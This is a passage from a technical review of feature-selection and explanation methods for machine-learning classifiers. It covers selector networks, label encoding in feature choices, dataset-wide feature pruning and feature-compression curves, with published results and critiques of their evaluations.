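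Ra-NEM's speed advantage is much clearer. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier on one graphics card, and each map then took a few thousandths of a second. RISE took 9.2 seconds per image on ResNet-50, so Ra-NEM is faster overall, including training, after about 76 images.

Ra-NEM is trained on insertion curves, so a high insertion score is partly a result of that training. But Ra-NEM also does better than RISE on a different measure: how much of the image must be removed, top-ranked pixels first, to change the predicted class. For ResNet-50, this is 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. For ConvNeXt, it is 21.2% with Ra-NEM's and 43.8% with RISE's.

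Another check in the paper is less convincing. Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, and the maps changed almost completely. They conclude that the selector reflects how the classifier works and has not just learned to outline objects. But the selector's input is the classifier's internal representations, which randomising the weights scrambles, so even a selector that only outlined objects would produce different maps.

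Ra-NEM has no penalty weight and no performance floor. A user can add a floor by keeping more of the top-ranked pixels until the retained score reaches it, which takes a few extra classifier calls. The resulting set is sufficient but may not be the smallest.

### Learn to Rank

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) also trains a selector on the deletion and insertion curves. Its loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks. Ra-NEM leaves out the usual deletion curve.

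The method replaces the sorting step with a table that has a row for each rank and a column for each part of the image. An entry starts higher when the part's score is closer to the target value for that rank. The method adds Gumbel noise, then rescales the rows and columns alternately until each adds up to about 1. An entry of 0.8 means the part mostly occupies that rank, and adding up the first k rows gives a soft mask for the top k parts. Unlike the mask in Ra-NEM, this mask can give a part a weight between 0 and 1.

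A table for all the pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image would have about 2.5 billion entries. Schinagl and colleagues therefore rank square regions, using a grid that varies between 7×7 and 28×28 and shifts at random. The finished maps have sharp outlines, although no region tested in training was narrower than 8 pixels. The selector takes its image features from DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision network. Some of the sharpness may therefore come from what DINOv3 learned about objects, not from what the classifier uses.

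On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ViT-B/16, the results were:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank, one pass | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| Learn to Rank, three extra steps | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS (tests subsets of image patches) | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| MDA (optimises the curves for each image) | 0.456 | 13.645 |

With one pass, the selector was about 70 times as fast as TIS but scored slightly lower. It scored higher than TIS only after three steps of further training on the image being explained, which amounts to a short search for each input. The one-pass prediction evidently had errors that a little training against the classifier's responses could correct. Møller and colleagues similarly attribute Ra-NEM's failures to the fact that it does not check its maps against the classifier's output. The two selectors' scores are not comparable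 because the tests used different images and replacement values.

### Sufficient subset training

Bassan, Eliav and Gur's method, sufficient subset training, builds the selector into the classifier. One network outputs a class and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with at least 0.5 form the selected set. The network then runs again on the masked input. The loss is

L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

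L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the full input, L_faith penalises masked predictions that differ from the network's own full-input prediction, and L_card is the sum of the feature values. Bassan, Eliav and Gur set λ to 1 and tuned ξ. L_faith encourages agreement but does not enforce it, so the level of agreement results from training and the user cannot set it.

The table shows the average results, with the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training:

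| Data | What happens to the other features | Share kept | Agreement | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Worst-case change of up to 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case change of up to 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | Worst-case change of up to 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| MNIST | Set to zero | 23.69% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| MNIST | Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
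| IMDB film reviews | Mask token | 28.96% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB film reviews | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |

The small sets in the first three rows are less impressive than they look because the other pixels change only slightly, leaving most of the picture visible. On MNIST, the average set grows from 11 pixels to 186 when the other pixels are set to zero. Even with only slight changes, the selected set failed to preserve the class for almost one in five ImageNet photographs.

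On the film reviews, SIS did slightly better with an ordinary classifier and mask tokens, keeping 22.6% of the words with 97.9% agreement. But the trained network was faster, taking a thousandth of a second compared with 15 seconds for SIS.

### From Pixels to Perception

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, trained a selector together with a classifier that sees only the masked image. The selector chooses among about 100 regions of similar pixels. Its loss is

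−log p(true class | masked image) + λ₁·(size penalty) + λ₂·(regulariser)

The size penalty is −log(1 − p̄) when p̄, the expected share of pixels kept, is above a limit τ, and zero otherwise. The regulariser discourages strong correlations between the selections of different regions. Because the first term uses the true label, the selector is trained to retain accuracy rather than to agree with an existing classifier.

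During training τ varies at random between 5% and 100%, so the finished selector can work at any size in that range. For a new image, the method raises τ in steps until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least 0.99, or 0.8 for ImageNet. This is a true floor, but on the classifier's confidence, and any class can meet it. A classifier that is 99% sure of the wrong answer passes. The method does not enforce a floor on accuracy, which came out as follows:

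| Dataset | Share of image kept | Full image | Selected regions | Evenly spaced pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| COCO-10 | 40% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

The last column shows results for a classifier that Vandenhirtz and Vogt trained on a regular grid of pixels, with no selection. It did about as well as the selector on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. High accuracy on 20% of the pixels is therefore no evidence that those pixels are special, since neighbouring pixels are so alike that a sparse grid still shows the whole image. This is why the method selects regions. On COCO-10, 47% of the pixels it kept lay on the labelled object, compared with 25% for a random choice.

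### Encoding the class in the choice of features

A selector could process a whole photograph, determine whether it belongs to class A or class B, and then remove everything except one pixel, chosen from the left half for class A or the right half for class B. A predictor trained on these masked photographs would soon learn to identify the class from the pixel's position. It would reach 100% accuracy even if every kept pixel were the same shade of grey.

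Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) observed this in practice in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X on MNIST to select a single pixel of each digit. Its predictor was 96.0% accurate, close to the 97.8% of a network given whole images. An evaluator that had not been trained on the selector's choices was 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

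A selector trained jointly with a classifier can encode the label in the position of a single pixel. An MNIST image has 784 positions, and the selector needs only ten of them, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained selector with a size penalty does best by keeping at most one feature.

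Requiring a minimum accuracy does not prevent a method from selecting features whose values are nearly uninformative. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest features with accuracy within 5% of the full-image network. L2X easily met this requirement with a single pixel, even though the selected pixel's value contained almost no information about the digit.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise definition. Let v be a set of features and a their values, and let E = 1 when the selector chooses v. The selection encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

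P(label | v has values a, and E = 1) ≠ P(label | v has values a)

It encodes if knowing that the selector chose these features gives information about the label beyond what their values give. In the left-right example with equally common classes, a grey left pixel gives class A a probability of 0.5. Knowing that the selector chose that pixel raises the probability to 1.

Encoding can also occur when the selected values are relevant. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label copies a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and copies b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A selector checks c and returns only the coin that the label copies. Given only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Given also that the selector chose a, the probability is 0.9, because the choice reveals that c is 1. A reader of the explanation would see a or b but would not learn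 that c mattered.

Jethani and colleagues describe a medical case of this kind. The result of a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. If a selector reads the troponin result but returns only the better image, the explanation omits the reason that image was chosen.

### Which evaluations detect encoding

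Retrained evaluation does not detect encoding because the new predictor can learn the code too, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns. Hooker and colleagues instead trained a new model on the features left after removing the selected ones, but this also fails to detect encoding. In the coin example, removing the relevant coin leaves two that carry no information about the label, so the encoding selection gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues show that FRESH, an evaluation from research on text, has the same weakness.

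EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues used on MNIST, trains on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5. Since these masks have no connection with the image, the evaluator can learn only from the values. Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that guarantee can fail when a size limit puts the best possible score out of reach, as the coin example shows. The table gives the expected log-likelihood of the label, where higher is better:

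| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant coin | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant coin | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If only one feature can be selected, the encoding selection scores best under EVAL-X. This weakness of EVAL-X is serious for constrained selection, which aims for small sets. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a similar failure on film reviews, where deliberately encoded selections of 10 to 100 tokens passed the EVAL-X test.

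STRIPE-X, developed by Puli and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight α times the average mutual information between the label and E, given the selected values. It is zero if and only if the selection does not encode. In the coin example, the encoding selection has an average mutual information of 0.10, and it drops to last place with α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used. For any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding selection, a large enough α ranks the non-encoding one higher. In practice, trained models must estimate the mutual information, and a large α magnifies their errors.

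Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test explanations from the language model Llama 3. The reviews in the test described a day and a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The researchers told the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 from guessing without reading the review.

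### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, applies the idea behind EVAL-X during training. The predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty for each feature chosen. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it cannot learn to infer the class from which features the selector chose.

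On MNIST, REAL-X had an accuracy of 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, where L2X had 11.4%. The seven-point gap for REAL-X suggests that its selector had partly adapted to its own predictor. In a test with 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

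REAL-X can still leave out a feature like c in the coin example. On three artificial datasets where one feature determined which others mattered, it always selected that feature when it could keep as many as it needed. But when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a similar simulation, it made the encoding choice on at least 80% of inputs. On composite images where a colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label, it always made that choice. This happens because, as in the coin example, the encoding choice scores highest under a tight limit, even with a predictor trained only on random masks.

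Training the predictor on random masks can also lower accuracy, because the predictor cannot adapt to the masks it will actually receive. In Vandenhirtz and Vogt's tests on ImageNet-9, REAL-X was 89.3% accurate and their own method was 94.4% accurate, but REAL-X was slightly more accurate on the full ImageNet.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt train their classifier on the selector's own masks, and so do Bassan, Eliav and Gur. Neither loss contains a term that prevents encoding. The 99.1% agreement on MNIST from 0.65% of the pixels (about five, surrounded by random values) would be a good result to test with STRIPE-X.

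Ra-NEM and Learn to Rank use a frozen classifier, which cannot learn a code. Their selectors can still learn masks that happen to trigger the right class. Dabkowski and Gal accept that their own selector could in theory learn such masks, but they expect this to be harder for a network that must work on every image than for a search that optimises one mask at a time.

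## Selecting one feature set for a whole dataset

A selector network can keep different features for every input, so somebody still has to collect all of them. A hospital that wants to stop running some of its blood tests, or a lender that wants a shorter application form, needs one set of columns that works for everybody:

minimise the number of columns, subject to accuracy ≥ t

Here accuracy is averaged over the dataset, usually for a model retrained on the remaining columns, since there is little reason to keep giving the original model placeholders for the removed ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give several reasons for using fewer columns: collection and storage cost less, the model is easier to understand, and European data protection law limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose.

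### Rank, prune, retrain, stop

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the rows into training, calibration and test sets. Train a model on all the columns, measure its accuracy on the calibration rows, and set the floor, for example one percentage point lower.
2. Rank the columns on the calibration rows, for example by the average size of their Shapley values.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked columns and retrain on the rest.
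4. Measure accuracy on the calibration rows again. If it is still above the floor, return to step 3. Otherwise restore the columns removed last.
5. Run the final model once on the test rows and report that accuracy.

The test rows are necessary because steps 3 and 4 may compare dozens of models on the same calibration rows, so a feature set can pass partly by luck. Accuracy on the test rows may fall below the floor, and deciding whether the shortfall is real requires a confidence bound.

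Ranking the columns again after each removal is safer. In the ear classifier, the two ears and the whiskers each have a Shapley value of 0.3, but once one ear is removed, the value of the other rises to 0.6. Removing two columns at a time from the original ranking could remove both ears.

A low average score does not make a column safe to remove. SHAP is the usual software for estimating Shapley values, and many scientists discard columns whose average absolute SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function of two features in which the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, although the function's output clearly depends on it. This is possible because SHAP combines values from different rows, and the outputs for combinations that never occur in the data can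 cancel the feature's real effect.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column separately before calculating the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a column can be removed if its average on the shuffled data is small, but a column with a large average may still be redundant. The ranking therefore only suggests an order of removal, and the accuracy check in step 4 has to enforce the floor.

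### Greedy elimination, L1 penalties and exact search

A dataset with 30 columns has about a billion possible feature sets. Pruning from a fixed ranking tests at most 30 of them. Backward elimination drops the least important remaining column at each step, as SIS does for a single input, and tests at most 465 sets. Forward selection starts with no columns and adds the most helpful one at each step. The lasso, which LIME uses to choose features, fits a linear model with an L1 penalty on the total size of its coefficients. Best-subset search finds the best set of each size.

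These methods can all disagree on three columns. Suppose a lender wants to predict applicants' monthly outgoings, which are the sum of rent and loan repayments. The columns are rent, repayments and the applicant's own estimate of the total. Rent and repayments vary independently with equal variance, and the error in the estimate has that variance too. The share of the variance in outgoings that a linear model can explain is:

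| Columns kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 67% |
| Rent, or repayments | 50% |
| Estimate and one of the others | 75% |
| Rent and repayments | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

The methods then select:

| Method | Floor of 60% | Floor of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset | Estimate | Rent and repayments |
| Forward selection | Estimate | All three |
| Backward elimination | Rent and repayments | Rent and repayments |
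| Lasso, then refitting | Estimate | All three |

Forward selection picks the estimate first and cannot remove it later. Backward elimination drops the estimate first because it adds nothing to the other two columns, and cannot restore it when one column would be enough. The lasso goes from one column to three as its penalty falls, so no penalty weight selects the pair. Size penalties on masks have the same problem, and Vidal and Ferry describe L1 control over the number of features as weak and indirect.

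The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. In this example (with the columns scaled to equal variance), the one-column lasso model explains at most 36% of the variance. Refitting it without the penalty raises this to 67%.

Exact search has become much more practical for linear models. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) report in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that statisticians long thought it was impossible beyond about 30 to 40 columns. Better solvers then extended it to thousands, and Vidal and Ferry report that a 2026 method running on graphics processors handles up to 100,000. One of the main techniques, branch and bound, relies on the assumption that removing columns never improves performance. If a set of columns falls below the accuracy floor, every subset of it must then fail too, so the search can skip them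 all. But removing a column can improve accuracy on new data, so the search may skip a good set. For a neural network, each set tested also requires another training run.

The subset that fits the available data best may not predict best on new data. In simulations, Hastie and colleagues found that best-subset search did better than the lasso when the signal was strong and worse when the data were noisy, because it fits the noise more closely. Forward selection performed about as well as best-subset search. The relaxed lasso, which partly undoes the lasso's shrinkage, performed best overall. It would be reasonable to start with one of the faster methods, check the result on held-out rows, and keep exact search for cases where the minimum itself matters.

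### Pruning an intrusion detector

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) used the rank-and-prune procedure on four network-traffic datasets, where the task is to distinguish attacks from normal connections. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* describes their work. Standard explanation methods can query the classifier with impossible connections, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags, so the researchers built "protocol-aware" versions. Their SHAP replaces missing values with values from harmless traffic, and one variant also repairs combinations that break protocol rules. Their version of integrated gradients starts from a real connection near the decision boundary instead of from all zeros.

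They ranked the inputs by average absolute attribution over 5,000 calibration samples. To decide how many to remove, they used a small random forest of 50 trees as a proxy, and stopped pruning when its macro-F1 had fallen by more than 0.01. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that are caught, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes equally.) They then retrained four classifiers on the surviving inputs: two neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. The table shows results for rankings that came from explaining a neural network, along with two conventional methods:

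| Method | Inputs removed | Median change in weighted F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, protocol-aware | 85.3% | −0.68 |
| SHAP, standard | 86.5% | −1.88 |
| Integrated gradients, protocol-aware | 90.5% | −0.89 |
| Integrated gradients, standard | 88.5% | −2.25 |
| LIME, protocol-aware | 84.3% | −4.27 |
| LIME, standard | 59.1% | −1.15 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 80.6% | −0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | 80.6% | −0.70 |

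The protocol-aware SHAP and integrated gradients rankings look good here, but when the ranking came from a random forest, protocol-aware SHAP lost more than standard SHAP (1.48 points compared with 1.15), though it also removed slightly more inputs. PCA still needs all the original measurements because it replaces the inputs with a smaller number of weighted combinations of them, so it is not a direct competitor. All four conventional methods in the audit stopped at 80.6%, and the results do not show how much they would have lost at 85% or 90%.

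The audit does not report enough to calculate the uncertainty of these medians, and it gives few measures of spread. For protocol-aware LIME, whose top features also changed between repeated runs, the middle half of the results spanned 8.12 points. The 0.01-point advantage of SHAP over PCA is therefore meaningless, and differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

Another problem is that the accuracy floor applied only to the proxy forest. A different model ranked the features, and four final classifiers produced the reported scores. The forest could lose about one point before pruning stopped, but the final classifiers lost a median of 4.27 points with protocol-aware LIME. Nine of the 16 methods in the full results had a median loss of more than one point. Guaranteeing a floor on the final classifier requires measuring that classifier's accuracy.

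The change of metric makes this worse. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so a small loss could hide a serious failure to detect rare attacks. Suppose 1% of connections are attacks, and F1 on the attacks falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while F1 on normal traffic stays the same. Macro-F1 falls by 20 points, but weighted F1 falls by only 0.4 points.

### Seventeen features out of 1,880

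A small set can also be a sign that the original features were poor. *Property-Specific Molecular Representations via Feature-Space Transfer Compression* (Banjafar and von Rudorff, 2026) predicts properties of small organic molecules from 1,880 features that summarise the distances and angles between nearby atoms. The model predicts a molecule's properties from those of similar molecules, and it weights each feature when measuring similarity.

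They learned the weights from a large pool of cheap, approximate calculations and gradually removed the features with the smallest weights. They then tested the result on accurate calculations for other molecules, with the error of the unweighted full-feature model as the floor. For total energy, 422 features were enough to match that model. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread across a molecule, 17 were enough. (The paper also gives the compression for this property as 98%, which would leave about 38 features, so the exact number is unclear.)

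Banjafar and von Rudorff explain that the set is so small because little of the description is useful for predicting the dipole moment. The dipole moment depends on charges across the whole molecule, but the features describe only local arrangements of atoms. The full model was therefore easy to match. An accuracy floor defined relative to the full model guarantees only that the small set is about as accurate as the full model, which may itself be inaccurate.

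With the features removed, the compressed model needed only 19% as much accurate training data to reach the same error. But the method also changed the weights of the features it kept, so removing features may not account for the whole gain.

The size of the set also depended on the data. For heat capacity, about 170 features were enough on the first dataset, but the same kind of description needed about 1,400 on a second dataset with more varied molecules and more chemical elements.

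### What retraining changes

As with retrained evaluation of saliency maps, a retrained model that meets the floor shows that the remaining columns contain enough usable information, not that the original model used them. Suppose the lender's old model relied entirely on the applicant's estimate. With a floor of 90%, best-subset search returns rent and repayments, neither of which the old model used. Many models can perform almost equally well while relying on different features, which Vidal and Ferry call the Rashomon effect.

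Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, kept the classifier frozen and studied the strictest version of the problem, in which one set of yes-or-no features must determine the classifier's output for every possible input. Suppose the ear classifier outputs "cat" at any score of 0.65 or above. For a photograph showing both ears, either ear is a sufficient set. If only one ear is visible, that ear is necessary, so a set that works for every photograph must include both. It can omit the whiskers, which never change the class.

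Bassan, Amir and Katz proved that this holds generally. Although a single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, there is only one minimal fixed set, and it consists of exactly the features that are necessary for at least one input. Greedy elimination therefore finds the smallest fixed set in whatever order it tests the features, with one verifier query per feature. For decision trees, this takes polynomial time, whereas finding the smallest set for a single input is NP-complete.

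This uniqueness depends on preserving every decision. If the model is retrained, two columns that record the same income in dollars and in euros are interchangeable, so there can be two equally small sets. A frozen model that averages the two columns may need both.

### When a set chosen per input does better

A fixed set has to include every feature that matters for any sizeable group of inputs, so choosing features separately for each input helps most when different inputs need different features. In the coin example from the discussion of encoding, coin c determines whether the label copies coin a or coin b, and the copy is correct with 90% probability. The best fixed pair of coins gives 70% accuracy, and a fixed set needs all three coins to reach 90%. But someone who looks at c first and then at the coin it picks out always needs only two coins to reach 90%.

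*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this active feature acquisition and compares it to a doctor who uses each test result to choose the next test. Each choice depends only on values already measured, so the features that are not chosen never have to be measured, whereas a selector network needs the whole input before it can choose.

The order of measurement can be hard to learn. Coin c alone gives no information about the label, so a method that always takes the most informative next feature starts with a or b and reaches only 70% accuracy with two coins. Schütz and colleagues built an artificial dataset to expose this kind of failure. They also distinguish a hard budget, which limits how much can be measured for each input, from a soft budget, which penalizes each measurement but allows more measurements for difficult inputs. The hard budget is easier to interpret, but some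 inputs may need more than it allows.

A per-input method can also look better than it is if it has access to the answer. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) simulates a reader who estimates a home's price and other characteristics from a few highlighted features. The simulation uses data on 1,521 homes and a loss that equals 1 when the reader sees no features. With ten features, the best scalable fixed set had a loss of 0.385. Choosing ten features separately for each home reduced the loss to 0.160, which is lower than the 0.236 from showing all 43 features.

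Guo and Spiess say that showing every feature does worse because weakly related features mislead the reader. But their selector chose features by calculating the reader's error for each home, including the error in the hidden price. It could therefore pick whichever features moved the estimate towards the right answer, which would be impossible for a home whose price is unknown. A simpler per-home rule, which highlighted whatever was most unusual about the home and did not use the price, had a loss of 0.460, worse than the fixed set. That rule also ignored correlations between features, so a better one might beat the fixed set without using the price.

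## Drawing a feature-compression curve and finding where performance erodes

Most of the selections described so far come with a performance figure for a single size, such as ten features per home or 17 out of 1,880. One figure does not show whether performance was about to collapse, or whether half as many features would have done just as well. A feature-compression curve shows both, because it plots performance at many sizes and uses a new selection for each. The steps are:

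1. Choose a measure of the amount of input kept for the horizontal axis. This can be the share of features, the size of the masked input as a compressed file, or an estimate of its information in bits.
2. Choose the retained score, retained accuracy or agreement for the vertical axis, and decide whether to test a frozen or a retrained classifier.
3. Pick the sizes to test, for example 100%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 2%. They should be closer together at the small end, where performance usually changes fastest.
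4. At each size, search for the best set of features from scratch, using one part of the data.
5. Measure how well each set performs on inputs that played no part in the search, and plot the results.
6. Draw a horizontal line at the performance floor.
7. Add a second curve for randomly selected features, averaged over several draws at each size.

The candidate selection is the feature set at the smallest size where the curve is still on or above the accuracy floor. The gap between this curve and the curve for random features is the benefit of choosing features carefully. Sarpong and Commey also compare insertion and deletion curves with a random ordering. The random features should have the same form as the selected ones, so a method that keeps whole regions should be compared with random regions, not scattered pixels.

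If the vertical axis is the retained score, it helps to rescale it, because a fully masked input rarely gets a score of zero. Selvaraj, Veloso and Rosenthal (2018), in *Classifier-Based Evaluation of Image Feature Importance*, used

share of confidence recovered = (score with kept pixels − score on base image) / (score on full image − score on base image)

where the base image is, for example, a blurred copy. If the classifier's confidence is 0.9 on the full image, 0.1 on the blurred copy and 0.7 with the kept pixels restored, those pixels recover 75% of the confidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns against directly comparing curves from models that differ in how confident they tend to be, and rescales each curve by its own minimum and maximum. Retained accuracy avoids this problem because it ignores confidence.

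### Why each size needs its own search

Suppose a classifier with features a, b and c gives these scores:

| Features kept | a | b or c | a with b or c | b and c | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

As in the film review, the best pair (b and c) leaves out the best single feature (a), so an insertion curve cannot show the best score at both sizes:

| Size | Insertion, ranking a, b, c | Insertion, ranking b, c, a | Feature-compression curve |
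|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a floor of 0.9, anyone following the first ranking would keep three features when two are enough. The area under an insertion curve also ignores how large the saliency scores are. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that it depends only on the order of the scores, which can be the same in two maps that look quite different.

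The best set of features of a given size may not contain the best smaller set, even when the features are statistically independent within each class. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave an example with yes-or-no features in which the best subset leaves out the best single feature. In an earlier example by Elashoff, which Cover (1974) discussed in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, the two best single features were not the best pair.

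An exact search is often impractical even for one subset size, so the points on the curve usually come from greedy searches, mask optimisation or selector networks. Each point is only the best result the search found, and a better search could raise it. A dip in the curve may therefore come from the search rather than the classifier.

A curve that falls as the size grows is a sign of a poor search. As with mask areas, the best possible performance on the data used for the search cannot fall if the size is only an upper limit. Carrying the best set found so far forward to larger sizes fixes the problem. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) do this in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* when they plot how much of a classifier's uncertainty disappears as they blur confusing pixels. Each point shows the largest reduction from blurring up to that many pixels.

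### Information curves

The number of pixels kept is an imperfect measure of how much information the classifier receives, so Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) used compressed file size instead in *XRAI*. XRAI is a saliency method that ranks image regions by their integrated gradients per unit of area. To compare it with other methods, they started from a blurred copy of each image and sharpened the pixels in the order given by a saliency map. At each step they ran the classifier on the partly sharpened image and compressed that image with lossless WebP. The horizontal axis is this image's compressed size as a share of the original's.

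The accuracy information curve groups the images by compressed size and plots the accuracy in each group. The softmax information curve plots the classifier's confidence in the original label, divided by its confidence on the full image.

Kapishnikov and colleagues objected to counting pixels for two reasons. A pixel count penalises maps that mark connected regions, which people find easier to read than scattered dots. It also treats all pixels as equally informative, although a sketch of a cat is much easier to recognise than a patch of fur with the same number of pixels. File size has the further advantage of including any information left in the background. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, fills the removed areas with blurred and distorted copies of the same image, so a mask that keeps 10% of the pixels can leave the classifier with more than 10% of the information.

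The areas under the curves for ResNet-50 show why a random line is useful:

| Order of sharpening | Softmax curve | Accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (coarse maps from the network's internal layers) | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 |

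Multiplying the gradient by the input did worse than choosing pixels at random, and an edge detector beat one version of integrated gradients on accuracy. XRAI and GradCAM were far above the random baseline but hardly differed from each other. That baseline is probably too low, because isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background compress badly, so fewer of them fit in a given file size. Choosing random regions would be a fairer comparison.

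These are still insertion curves, since each follows one saliency map throughout. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred a full ranking to the smallest sufficient region because that region can omit a redundant clue that a developer would want to know about, such as the snow behind a husky.

### Mixed-resolution images and bit costs

Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, used masks to save storage space. Their method, NICE, trains a selector network with penalties on the size and roughness of the mask. It keeps the selected pixels sharp and averages the rest over blocks of b×b pixels. The image is unchanged when b = 1, and the background becomes one constant colour when the block is as large as the image.

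Li and Ji plotted file size and accuracy for seven block sizes from 1 to 64 on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object. With a block size of 8, the average file shrank from 87 to 54 kilobytes and accuracy fell from 78.30% to 74.95%. Lowering the resolution of the whole image by the same factor made the files slightly smaller but reduced accuracy to 30.83%. Keeping detail in the right places made a large difference, although part of the accuracy gap may come from fine-tuning, which let NICE's classifier adapt to mixed-resolution images.

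The ratio 54/87 compares file sizes, and the classifier still receives the average colour of every block in the background, so the result does not show that it uses only 60% of the pixels, as Li and Ji interpret it. The curve is also weak evidence of how many features are necessary, because the selector, trained with b = 16, produces the same mask at every block size and only the background changes.

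Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When Less Is More*, dropped the mask altogether. Their method, SimpleBits, trains a network to redraw each image in a simpler form. It measures simplicity with Glow, a generative model trained on a large collection of small photographs, which assigns a probability p(x) to every image x:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

where d is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 2 bits per dimension it costs 6,144 bits, or 768 bytes. Training minimises

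λ·(bit cost) + classification loss

and each value of λ produces one point on the curve. SimpleBits therefore simplifies the images afresh for every point, which the XRAI and NICE curves do not. Accuracy fell as the images became simpler, and it fell more sharply on CIFAR-10 than on easier datasets such as MNIST. At equal bit cost, the simplified images preserved more accuracy than blurred or JPEG-compressed ones.

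The vertical axis shows accuracy on the original images for classifiers that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on the simplified ones. They did not optimise accuracy on the simplified images alone because the simplifying network could then have turned every image of a class into the same picture, much as a selector can encode the class in its choice of pixels. The curve therefore shows how much a classifier can learn from simplified images, not how much of an image an existing classifier needs. A low bit cost doesn't identify a small set of features, since the network can alter every pixel. Because λ is a penalty weight, some bit costs may be unreachable at any value of λ.

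### Fidelity-complexity curves

White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, drew curves for simple models that imitate a more complex classifier, one that can give an input several labels at once. The horizontal axis is the number of features per label, and the vertical axis is the AUC. Here, AUC means the probability that the simple model gives a higher score to a random case where the classifier assigned a label than to a random case where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

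On Emotions, a dataset of music clips, decision trees reached an AUC of 0.858 with about three features but only 0.764 with about 20, because the larger trees overfitted. The AUC of White's linear model, FLEX, rose steadily to 0.969 with all the features. White concludes that FLEX users do not need to worry about the number of features.

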